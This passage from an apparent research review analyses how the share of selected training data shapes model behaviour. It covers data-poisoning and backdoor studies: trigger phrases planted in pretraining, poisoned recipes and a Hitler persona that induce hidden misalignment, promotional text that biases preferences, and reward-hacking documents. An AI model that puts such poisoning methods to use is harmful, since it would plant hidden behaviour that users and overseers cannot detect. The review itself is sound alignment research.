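In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the trigger appeared only in the special documents. Adding ordinary text could not weaken the response the model had learned to give after the trigger, because that text never contained the trigger. The models still behaved normally without it. This result is compatible with the image experiment if the effect depends on the selected examples' share of the training data for a particular context, rather than their share of the whole corpus.

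The rare context that triggers misaligned behavior can be an ordinary topic as well as a secret phrase. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. When fish dishes made up 20% of the set, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip. As the share of poisonous recipes rose to 30%, misaligned answers began to appear on the usual questions too, especially in GPT-4.1.

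In another of their experiments, the training set contained 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner, among 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions asked for the same unusual answer format. After training, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler in 31% of its answers when asked for its name in that format, but it behaved normally when the format wasn't requested.

Halder and colleagues studied the opposite situation, in which corrupted text damages a model's predictions of ordinary text. They used larger shares than studies of triggers do, because they wanted to change the model's overall quality. Their theory begins with a simple argument for why small shares might do little harm. If a model fits clean text as well as it can, a small corrupted share ε moves its parameters by an amount proportional to ε. Near the best fit, a small move costs almost nothing, and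 the damage grows only with the square of the move:

damage ≈ k · ε²

Here k is a constant that depends on the model and the data. Under this square law, cutting the share to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth. The damage they measured did not follow the law, and they attribute the difference to rare but informative examples in the clean data. The argument still shows why ordinary text can protect behavior in ordinary contexts but do little to protect against a trigger that never appears in it.

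Most text that a developer would select for its values is about ordinary situations. A web page that praises obedience shares its vocabulary and subject with many pages that criticize obedience, and the developer wants to change how the model answers everyone, not only users who type a certain phrase. But some values may come up mostly in unusual situations. Few web pages describe an AI system finding out that it will be replaced, so a modest number of documents could supply much of what a model learns about that case.

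### Uniform messages

The examples within each of these experiments were also consistent. Every triggered document from Souly's team taught the same response, and all the passages in each set from Graf's team promoted the same company. Solaiman and Dennison checked their 80 answers against a single set of positions. When examples are consistent, each training step moves the model in a similar direction, and a few dozen steps can add up to a visible change.

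Web text that passes a value score is much less consistent. A sermon and a guide to accounting may both score high for honesty. Classifier errors also add unrelated documents, such as the domain-registration records that Minder's team found among supposedly harmful pages. The rest of the corpus contains text for and against the same value. Ouyang's mixtures are closer to this case because they combine correct and incorrect answers about the same subject. In those mixtures, even a minority of correct answers kept general misalignment low.

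### Late positions

The 80 answers for GPT-3 also had the advantage of coming last in training, like the documents about AI that Tice's team added in the last billion tokens.

Where the examples fall in training matters less when the learning rate stays the same and little training follows. Souly and colleagues added triggered text to Pythia after about a quarter, half and nearly all of its pretraining. They kept the learning rate the same and tested the model right away, and it learned the response equally fast each time. In fine-tuning, where they tested only at the end, order made a large difference. Triggered examples placed first had mostly lost their effect by then. When the examples came last, about 100 were enough, but only if the learning rate had not already dropped close to zero.

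A model usually trains on documents selected from the web during pretraining, before much more text and then post-training. Graf and colleagues measured how much of such documents' effect remained after later training. After pretraining with 0.1% promotional text, their largest model favored the promoted company 19.0 points more often than a clean model did. After fine-tuning on ordinary chat and safety examples, none of which promoted the companies, the difference was 2.6 points. In the smallest model, the difference fell less, from 18.6 points to 7.4. After fine-tuning, the share of promotional text made little difference in the largest model, which still showed an increase of 2.3 points when the share was a hundred times smaller, at 0.001%.

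## When a small share teaches nothing

In the experiment by Graf's team, promotional text that made up 0.01% of all tokens changed which company a small model favored. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu et al., 2025) shows that a model of about the same size can learn almost nothing from documents that make up a quarter of its training data. The documents were biographies of invented people, so the experiment measured memory for facts, not values. But Gu's team found sharp thresholds in pretraining, and their explanation predicts where such thresholds lie.

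### Biographies mixed into web text

The method comes from earlier work on how much language models can store. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) describes a version in which each invented person has six randomly chosen attributes, including a birth date, a university and an employer, and a program uses templates to turn them into sentences. Gu and colleagues used five attributes and varied the wording each time a biography appeared. Because the attributes are random, knowing one biography doesn't help a model predict another, so it has to store each one separately.

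The team tested a model's memory by giving it the start of a sentence, such as "Clara Whitlock was born in the city of". A fact counted as memorized only if the model continued with the exact answer. Random guessing would be right 0.44% of the time, averaged over the five attributes.

The team mixed the biographies with educational web pages from FineWeb-Edu and pretrained models from scratch on 32 billion tokens. A model with 70 million parameters, trained on mixtures with 320,000 biographies, learned almost nothing at shares up to 25%, and its accuracy improved steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained with 1.28 million biographies, stayed near zero up to a share of 30% and reached 80% accuracy at 40%. Accuracy also jumped when the team kept the share fixed and increased the model's size.

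Longer training did not remove the threshold. At a share of 20%, the smaller model still failed after seeing each biography about 3,000 times, even though at shares above 30% it had started learning after a few hundred. This suggests that total exposure does not determine the effect.

The smaller model probably had room for the biographies, but training used its capacity for something else. *Physics of Language Models* estimates that a language model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, which would be 140 million bits for this model. Each biography contains roughly 50 bits of random information, so all 320,000 contain about 16 million bits.

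### How limited capacity produces a threshold

Because a model can store only so much, training favors whatever reduces the total prediction error most. Gu and colleagues compare this to packing a knapsack, where items are chosen by their value relative to their size. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) supports the idea that capacity is fixed. Once a model was full, adding more text did not increase the total amount it memorized, and it memorized less about each text.

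Suppose storing one fact, such as a person's city of birth, takes b bits of capacity. A model that has stored the fact saves about b bits of prediction error each time it comes up in training. If biographies make up a share r of the training data, and the fact comes up p times per token of biography text, storing it saves about r·p·b bits per training token. The saving per bit of capacity is therefore about r·p, which is the same for every fact in the biographies.

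The model could also use that capacity to predict web text better. Here the returns diminish, because the first bits capture common words and grammar while later ones capture ever rarer patterns. If a model that devotes M bits to web text has a prediction error of C + A/M^α per token, one more bit saves αA/M^(α+1) per web token. Web text makes up 1 − r of the data, so the biographies are worth storing only if

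r·p > (1 − r) · αA/M^(α+1)

The critical share r* is the point where the two sides are equal:

r*/(1 − r*) = αA/(p·M^(α+1))

Below r*, an ideal learner stores no biographies, because web text is still the best use of its last bit of capacity. Above r*, all the biographies become worth storing at almost the same share, because each fact is equally common. As the biographies take capacity away from web text, though, the remaining web patterns become more valuable, so there is a range of shares in which the model stores only some of the facts.

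The condition does not depend on the number of training steps. Longer training repeats the biographies more often, but it also supplies more web text, so the balance between them stays the same. The theory describes the best possible learner of a given size, which real training only approximates.

If capacity is proportional to the number of parameters, r*/(1 − r*) falls as a power of model size, with exponent α + 1. When r* is small, this ratio is nearly equal to r*, so the threshold r* follows approximately the same power law. Gu and colleagues confirmed in experiments that the threshold follows a power law.

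In a made-up example, a set has 1 million facts, each with 20 tokens of biography text. Each fact then comes up once every 20 million biography tokens, so p = 5 × 10⁻⁸. If one more bit used for web text would save 1.25 × 10⁻⁸ bits per web token, and α = 0.2, the critical share is 20%. The table shows how it changes.

| Change to the example | r*/(1 − r*) | Critical share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 20% |
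| Model twice as large | 0.109 | 9.8% |
| Model ten times as large | 0.016 | 1.6% |
| A quarter of the facts, each four times as often | 0.063 | 5.9% |
| Half as many tokens per fact | 0.125 | 11.1% |

The last two rows correspond to remedies that Gu and colleagues tested. One kept only a random subset of the biographies, so that each remaining one appeared more often at the same share. The other restated the facts more compactly, which fit more mentions into the same number of tokens. Both helped models learn facts at shares that had previously been too low. So when the full set of biographies is below the threshold, a developer can teach a model more facts by training it on only some of them.

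### Interference between updates

A capacity limit explains which facts an ideal learner would store, but not how training leaves the others out. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, using a simple network that learned 32 tasks at once. They proved that the network's best solution keeps features in order of utility, which is how often a task comes up multiplied by how much the feature helps with it. This is nearly the same ranking as in the knapsack argument.

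In small networks, each batch of a rare task left a trace, but updates for common tasks overwrote it before the next batch arrived. Larger networks had already learned the common tasks well, so those tasks caused only weak updates and the traces of rare tasks accumulated. Similarly, among language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, only the larger ones learned artificial tasks that came up rarely. When the team kept a task's overall frequency the same but grouped its examples into bunches up to 100 batches apart, longer gaps led to worse learning.

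Interference could explain why thousands of exposures did not help in the biography experiment, since the model may have forgotten what it learned from each one before the next. It also suggests that the timing of documents can matter even when their share and exposure are equal, as it did for Tice's team.

### Other experiments on facts

The capacity account predicts that a small set of facts needs only a small share. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), an algorithm adjusted the training data of a 1-billion-parameter model, using up to 10,000 paraphrases of each of four invented texts, until the model had learned the facts in them. The insertions totaled 26 million tokens, or 0.012% of the training data, which is about 0.003% per text. That is thousands of times smaller than the critical shares for the biographies, but each text held only a handful of facts and the model was larger.

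Not every experiment on facts shows a threshold. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) inserted invented facts into the training data of models with 360 million parameters. Each doubling of the number of exposures raised accuracy by about the same amount. All the numbers of exposures tested may have been above the threshold, or the facts may have differed in how easy they were to learn.

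Differences in how often topics appear would also smooth the curve. The invented biographies all appeared equally often, so they crossed the threshold together, but some real people and topics are mentioned far more than others. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that larger models recall progressively rarer topics. That study compared existing models, so it can't establish that frequency caused the difference, but its finding is consistent with topics crossing separate thresholds that together produce a gradual rise.

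### Whether dispositions need a smaller share

A disposition, such as a tendency to be honest with users, may take up far less capacity than hundreds of thousands of unrelated facts, and it would be useful more often. If a set of documents shows AI systems being honest, learning that tendency helps a model predict part of nearly every document slightly better, while learning Clara Whitlock's birthplace helps only with the sentences about it. On the capacity account, both differences lower the threshold for learning a disposition.

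Suppose that, in the example above, a disposition takes 1,000 bits to store and saves 1 bit every 500 tokens in the documents that show it. Each bit of capacity then saves 2 × 10⁻⁶ bits per token of those documents, 40 times as much as a bit used for a biography, and the critical share falls from 20% to about 0.6%. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how much capacity a disposition takes in pretraining. The lower threshold is therefore an inference from the theory, though several experiments are relevant to it.

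Gu and colleagues also tested a general procedure, calculating the slope of a line through two points. Models learned it from examples that made up a tiny share of all tokens. Their accuracy still rose abruptly, so a procedure can also have a threshold, but apparently a much lower one than a large set of facts does.

The artificial tasks that Huang and colleagues gave their language models also differed in complexity. In one, the model had to learn a hidden order of 100 tokens, which it can represent along a single direction in its activations. The other, addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock, requires several periodic patterns. To show the effect of model size, the team used the ordering task at a frequency about 3,000 times lower than the addition task. The gap suggests that a simple rule needs far fewer examples, although the team did not choose these frequencies to compare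 the two thresholds.

The promotional text from Graf's team is the closest comparison to the biographies, because it also went into pretraining and the smallest model was about the same size. Its effect showed no sign of a threshold. That fits the capacity account, since a preference for one of two companies takes very little capacity to store and the passages kept repeating it. However, such a preference is closer to a single fact than to a broad tendency such as honesty.

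Evidence from larger models is harder to interpret. Kumar's team found a large change in stated belief at a 1% share, but they fine-tuned a finished model with 32 billion parameters. Tice's team added documents about well-behaved AI systems at a 1% share in pretraining, which strongly affected a model about 100 times the size of the smaller one in the biography experiment. With the exponent of 1.2 from the example, the threshold for facts would also be about 250 times lower in a model that much larger, so the success of the documents about AI doesn't show that dispositions are easier to learn than facts.

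Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) measured how small a change to a finished model can alter its behavior. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, they trained only 13 added parameters, or 26 bytes, in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. With reinforcement learning, its accuracy on grade-school math problems rose from 76% to 91%. Supervised training on example answers, which uses the same next-token objective as pretraining, raised accuracy to only 83%, and generally needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Even a million parameters would be a tiny part of the model, so the result still suggests that a small update can produce a general change in behavior. But the model could already do most of the math. Elsewhere in the paper, the untrained model scored 88%, which suggests that part of the gain came from how the model was prompted or graded. Redirecting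 an ability that a model already has may take much less information than learning it during pretraining.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) studies behavior closer to values. The researchers made a 14-billion-parameter model broadly misaligned by training a single rank-1 adapter, a small add-on that changes the model's activity along one direction. The effect depended heavily on minor properties of the training data. A few good examples appeared to erase the misalignment almost at once, largely because the answers differed in length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the model misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. A change this easy to produce and reverse may be as much a shift in style as a stable disposition.

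General rules also take up some capacity. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that rules and separate facts compete for a single information budget, and its experiments suggest that more complex rules can require larger models. "Always agree with the user" is a simple rule, but being honest while respecting other people's privacy involves many exceptions. A model that learned each exception separately would be storing something more like a list of facts.

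Web text also contains many documents that contradict any given disposition. A model that became more honest in every context would predict stories about liars worse, so the easiest way to reduce prediction error may be to learn which kinds of documents call for honesty. The disposition would then depend on context, and a test in the wrong context could miss it. Dubiński and colleagues found this kind of dependence in fine-tuned models, which showed misalignment when prompts resembled code. The misalignment could persist even after they trained the models further on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. An experiment that varied the share of value-selected documents but used only standard questions could therefore find a threshold well above the share at which the model began to learn the disposition.

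## The curves compared

The experiments so far have produced nearly straight lines, curves that level off, thresholds and a U shape. The table compares the main series. None of these experiments varied a score for values, so the second column lists what each varied instead. The number of doses includes zero where the team also trained a model without the selected data.

| Study | What varied | Doses | Stage | Response | Shape | Runs per dose | Share separated from count? |
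|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Web text removed by toxicity score | 6, from 0 to 39% removed | Pretraining | Toxic continuations | Flat, then nearly straight | 1 | No |
| Prabhumoye and colleagues | Samples tagged as non-toxic | 3, from 3.8 to 31.1% | Pretraining | Toxic continuations with the tag in the prompt | Saturating | Unclear | Partly |
| Li and colleagues | 4chan text added | 6, from 0 to 25% | Pretraining | Toxicity score | Rising up to 20% before treatment, U-shaped after | 2 | No |
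| Tice and colleagues | Text about AI removed by keyword, or synthetic documents added | 2 each: 9.3% removed, 1% added | Pretraining and midtraining | Two-option questions | Unknown | 1 | No |
| Baines and colleagues | Synthetic documents about a fictional charter | 5, from 0 to 50 million tokens | Midtraining | Choice of crew | Rising, starting to flatten | 1 | Count varied at a fixed share of the stage |
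| Kumar and colleagues | Synthetic documents about AI users | 5, from 0 to 100% | Fine-tuning | Stated belief; money sent | Saturating; unclear | 3 | No |
| Jose and Stastny | Synthetic documents about reward hacking | 3, from 1 to 50% | Fine-tuning | Misalignment score | Nearly flat | Apparently 1 | No |
| Friedrich and colleagues | Images flagged as unsafe | 5, from 0 to 9.6% | Training from scratch | Unsafe images | Saturating | 1 to 5 | Yes |
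| Souly and colleagues | Documents with a trigger phrase | 3, from 100 to 500 documents | Pretraining | Response to the trigger | Threshold | 3 | Largely |
| Graf and colleagues | Promotional passages | 4, from 0 to 0.1% | Pretraining | Preference for a company | Saturating | Unclear | Partly |
| Gu and colleagues | Invented biographies | Several, up to at least 40% | Pretraining | Exact recall | Threshold | Unclear | Partly |

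Five of the eleven series flatten, or begin to flatten, at higher doses. Both thresholds come from unusual material: a phrase that ordinary text never contains, and a large set of unrelated facts that compete for a model's limited capacity.

The share of selected data mattered more than the number of examples for unsafe images, but the reverse was true for triggers and promotional passages. When Baines and colleagues lengthened midtraining while keeping their documents at half of the text, the effect grew. Ordinary training data weakens the effect of a trigger, a company slogan or a fictional charter much less than it weakens the effect of toxic writing or unsafe pictures.

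### Change per percentage point

Dividing the change in behavior by the change in share seems a natural way to compare these results.

| Study | Change in the data | Change in the response | Per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues, non-toxic prompts | 39.2% of C4 removed | 22.0 points | 0.56 |
| Li and colleagues, untreated model on Toxigen | 4chan share from 0 to 10% | 8.1 points | 0.81 |
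| Tice and colleagues, filter | 9.3% removed | 13.8 points | 1.5 |
| Tice and colleagues, aligned documents | 1% added | 35.5 points | 36 |
| Kumar and colleagues, stated belief | Share from 0 to 1% | 51.1 points | 51 |
| Kumar and colleagues, stated belief | Share from 1 to 100% | 33.4 points | 0.34 |
| Friedrich and colleagues | Share from 0 to 1.2% | 4.1 points | 3.4 |
| Friedrich and colleagues | Share from 5 to 9.6% | 0.9 points | 0.2 |
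| Graf and colleagues, largest model | Share from 0 to 0.001% | 11.2 points | 11,200 |
| Graf and colleagues, largest model | Share from 0 to 0.1% | 19.0 points | 190 |

The ratios run from 0.2 to 11,200, and most of that range comes from the choice of doses. On a Hill curve with h = 1, the slope starts at A/K, and the average slope between zero and a share p is A/(K + p). A team that tests only p = K finds half the starting slope, and a team that tests only p = 9K finds a tenth of it. Two teams could therefore study the same curve and report ratios that differ fivefold.

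The result also depends on how toxic responses are counted. Longpre's team counted a prompt as toxic if any of 25 continuations was toxic, which gives the 0.56 in the table. On prompts that mention a gender, race or religion, the team counted single responses, and the same filter lowered the rate of toxic responses from 3.9% to 1.2%. For the same pair of models, that is 0.07 points per percent of data removed, an eighth of the figure in the table.

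Another problem is density, meaning how much of the selected data bears on the behavior. The change in behavior per percentage point of selected data can vary even within one experiment. In the image corpus with 1.2% unsafe pictures, Friedrich and colleagues report that weapons and substance abuse made up 37.5% of the unsafe images but accounted for only 0.8 points of the increase in unsafe output, while nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8 points. For each percentage point of the whole corpus that a category made up, the increase was about 1.8 points for weapons and substance abuse and 5.3 points for nudity.

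The two results from Tice and colleagues probably differ in large part because the synthetic documents contained a higher share of relevant text. Nearly every synthetic document described an AI system making a relevant choice, while the keyword filter also caught networking advertisements and text about school robotics clubs. Suppose, for illustration, that only 4% of the flagged text affected the model's answers. The filter would then have removed relevant text equal to about 0.37% of the corpus. Its effect would have been 37 points per percentage point of relevant text, about the same as for the synthetic documents.

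### Evidence within a context

A simple formula can connect these results. Let k be the number of training passages that show a behavior in some context, and m the number that show a different behavior in the same context. A model that imitates its training text perfectly, and can tell contexts apart, shows the behavior at a rate of

k/(k + m)

Suppose the corpus has N passages, of which a share p show the behavior and a share c show the alternative. Then k = pN and m = cN, so N cancels and the rate is p/(p + c). This is a Hill curve with h = 1 that starts at zero, and its half-effect share K equals c. If only 0.1% of a corpus shows how AI systems act under pressure, another 0.1% showing different behavior is enough to bring the rate to one half.

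If a trigger never appears in ordinary text, m is zero and the formula gives 100% from a single example. Real models need more examples, partly because they bring expectations from the rest of their training. The formula can include these as a number of imaginary passages a, in which the behavior occurs at rate q0:

q = (k + a·q0)/(k + m + a)

When m = 0, only the count k matters, not the size of the corpus. The next table uses invented numbers, with a = 100 and q0 = 0. In the common context, competing passages make up 1% of the corpus.

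| Context | Passages in corpus | Selected (k) | Competing (m) | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 1 million | 250 | 0 | 71% |
| Trigger | 20 million | 250 | 0 | 71% |
| Common | 1 million | 250 | 10,000 | 2.4% |
| Common | 20 million | 250 | 200,000 | 0.1% |
| Common | 20 million | 5,000 | 200,000 | 2.4% |

In the common context, the same 250 passages lose nearly all their effect in the larger corpus. To restore the effect, a developer has to bring the selected passages back to their original share of the training data.

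The formula also shows how adding 1% of targeted documents can have a larger effect than removing 9% of mixed ones. In a hypothetical corpus of 1 million documents, 90,000 mention AI. Only 2,000 of those show an AI system facing a hard choice, and it behaves badly in half of them. Here k counts the bad examples, with a = 500 and q0 = 25%. The filter replaces the 90,000 flagged documents with unrelated text but misses a tenth of the relevant ones. The last column gives the rates that Tice and colleagues measured in base models on questions with matching documents.

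| Corpus | Bad examples | Good examples | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1,000 | 1,000 | 45% | 44.7% |
| 9% removed | 100 | 100 | 32% | 30.9% |
| 1% good examples added | 1,000 | 11,000 | 9% | 9.2% |
| 9% removed, 1% good examples added | 100 | 10,100 | 2% | 4.2% |
| 1% bad examples added | 11,000 | 1,000 | 89% | 50.8% |

The filter removes good and bad examples equally, so their ratio stays at one to one and the only effect is that the model relies more on its general expectations. Adding the 10,000 new documents changes the ratio to eleven to one.

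The formula is only an illustration. Its inputs are invented to reproduce the first three measured rates, so the match in those rows is no evidence for it. The fourth row is roughly right, but the fifth is badly wrong, since the misaligned documents raised the measured rate by only 6 points. Some of the models' answers depended on the position of the options, which pulls rates toward 50%, but that is unlikely to account for the whole gap. The formula also ignores when documents appear in training, although a tenth as many misaligned documents raised the rate by 22 or 29 points when they came late.

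It also cannot produce a sharp threshold. With m = 0, going from 100 to 250 examples raises the rate by at most 23 points, whatever the value of a, but Souly's models learned nothing from 100 documents and the full response from 250. It cannot produce the U-shaped curve for 4chan text either, because more toxic examples always raise k. Finally, it assumes that training in one context doesn't affect behavior in another, but the poisoned fish recipes in the experiment by Dubiński and colleagues eventually affected answers to ordinary questions.

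The weakest point is the word "context". The formula doesn't determine which documents belong to the same context, so an analyst who draws the boundary after seeing the results can make almost any outcome fit. A fair test would define the context in advance and count the evidence in it.

### Political leaning in data and in models

Research on politics comes close to such a count. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled between 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each of six open training datasets and had language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 94 to 96% of the documents in the pretraining and midtraining datasets were neutral. Among the rest, the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents ranged from 1.66 to 2.55. The ratio was higher in two post-training datasets,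 at 4.46 and 6.28.

On a test set of news articles, the classifier recognized 59% of left-leaning articles and 75% of right-leaning ones, so the true ratios may be higher. But the team found the same tilt in three of the datasets when they counted articles from news outlets with a known leaning instead of using the classifier.

The team then looked at eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. For each issue, they counted the documents in support (S) and in opposition (O) and calculated a stance:

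(S − O)/(S + O)

This measure is the within-context share k/(k + m), rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The researchers measured the models' stances with 239 statements from voting guides in seven European countries. They presented each statement in 72 ways and sampled 30 answers for each.

Across the eight issues, the OLMo 3 base model's stances correlated at 0.92 with those in its pretraining data and at 0.91 with those in its midtraining data. The correlation was 0.88 for Falcon 2, another open model. For Pythia it was 0.66, which is not statistically significant with only eight issues. Pythia also gave many invalid answers.

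These correlations are what the formula would lead one to expect, but they are a weak test of it. The stances in the four pretraining and midtraining datasets were themselves nearly alike, with an average correlation of 0.96. If a model's stances have a correlation of 0.92 with dataset A, and A has a correlation of 0.96 with dataset B, then the model's correlation with B must be at least 0.77, even if the model never trained on B:

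0.92 × 0.96 − √((1 − 0.92²)(1 − 0.96²)) ≈ 0.77

A high correlation therefore does not show that a model got its stances from its own corpus rather than from something all the corpora share. It also does not measure the size of the response. If every stance in a model were exactly a tenth as strong as in its data, the correlation would still be 1. OLMo's correlation rose only from 0.91 to 0.96 between midtraining and supervised fine-tuning, although the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents was almost four times as high in the fine-tuning data. Ceron and colleagues caution that changing the data might not shift a model's stance in proportion.

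An earlier experiment did change the data. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, continued the pretraining of two small early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from news sites or Reddit. They then gave the models the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that produces a social and an economic score, each from −10 to 10.

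Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left and right-leaning text to the right, but most shifts were small. For RoBERTa, the Reddit corpora changed the social score by 1.60 points on average and the news corpora by 0.64. Left-leaning Reddit text caused the largest shift, moving RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03. Larger corpora and more passes through them did not push the model toward either extreme, and its economic scores stayed close to the center.

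Each partisan corpus made up 100% of the additional training data. The shifts may have been small because the earlier training still had a strong influence, or because many articles on a partisan news site touch on none of the 62 statements. The test was also crude. RoBERTa only fills in missing words, so Feng and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to words such as "agree" and "disagree" after each statement.

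The content of partisan text seems to matter as well as its amount. When the team split the corpora at Donald Trump's first inauguration on January 20, 2017, models trained on the later text were further from the center in most cases.

The small shifts are consistent with the high correlations, because a model's stances can vary across issues with the political balance of its whole training corpus and still move little when a developer adds more partisan text at the end of training. To find the dose-response curve for political leaning, a team would have to pretrain models on corpora with different ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning text.

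### Other explanations for the flattening

A curve can flatten because scores are near the test's maximum. In the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, stated belief reached 97.8% with the first corpus. Log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), can correct for this because they have no upper limit. On that scale, the first 1% of antisocial documents raised belief by 2.5 units, and the other 99% raised it by 3.2. The first 1% thus produced 44% of the total effect, compared with 60% when measured in percentage points, so the ceiling explains only part of the flattening.

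A better solution is to run the dose series on a question whose scores stay below the ceiling at the highest dose. The same team used one such question when it asked models to divide AI users among the possible motives. The original model assigned 4.6% of users to the antisocial motive, and the copies trained only on the first antisocial corpus assigned 67.9%.

Scorer error can also bend a curve, depending on where the errors occur. If a judge flags a fraction s of bad outputs and mistakenly flags a fraction f of good ones, and the true rate of bad outputs is q, the measured rate is f + (s − f)q. If s and f stay constant, a straight line stays straight but becomes less steep.

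Errors in selecting the training data are more troublesome if they grow as the cutoff drops. In a made-up case, 80% of the highest-scoring 1% of a corpus is truly toxic, but only 20% of the next 4% is. Removing the first 1% takes out truly toxic text equal to 0.8% of the corpus, and removing all 5% takes out 1.6%. If each percent of truly toxic text adds 5 points of toxic output, removing the first 1% lowers toxic output by 4 points, and removing the next 4% lowers it by only 4 more. Toxic output falls in a straight line with the amount of truly toxic text removed, but it would appear to level off on a graph against the nominal share. This could affect any series that lowers a cutoff step by step, such as the one on the Pile, where the benefit leveled off. It cannot explain the flattening for synthetic documents, because a language model wrote them to carry the message.

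Repetition may have flattened the curves for unsafe images and promotional passages, where the higher doses were largely copies. It does not explain the flattening for the antisocial documents, because Kumar's team trained the model on each one about three times at every nonzero share. But thousands of different documents repeated the same claim about AI users, so the later ones may have taught the model little that was new.

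Some of the smooth curves may really be steps. The Hill curve through the published belief figures has a K of about 0.7% and predicts that a share of 0.1% raises endorsement by about 11 points over web text alone. On a 30-question test, that is about three more endorsing answers per copy. If belief instead jumps at some share between 0.1% and 1%, the expected increase at 0.1% is zero, and three copies at each share are barely enough to distinguish the two curves.

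The same team also tested the mixed-corpus models at eight points during training. These results add detail, but the points can't be treated as clean extra doses. The first three, at steps 13, 39 and 130, fell within a 300-step warm-up, while the learning rate was still rising, so a slow start could come from the training schedule instead of a threshold. Missing answers also add noise at higher doses. One copy trained on a 10% share gave valid answers to only 8 of 10 questions in one of the three formats and 7 of 10 in another.

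Testing two doses, one at a third of K and one at three times K, would distinguish the curves better than testing many at the extremes. At these two doses, a curve with h = 1 reaches 25% and 75% of the maximum effect, while a steep curve with h = 6 reaches about 0.1% and 99.9%. But the team has to know K roughly in advance and train enough models at each dose. In the image experiment, the maximum effect was about 10 points, so the curves would differ by only 2.5 points at each dose. The five models that Friedrich and colleagues trained without unsafe images differed from one another by up to 4.8 points.
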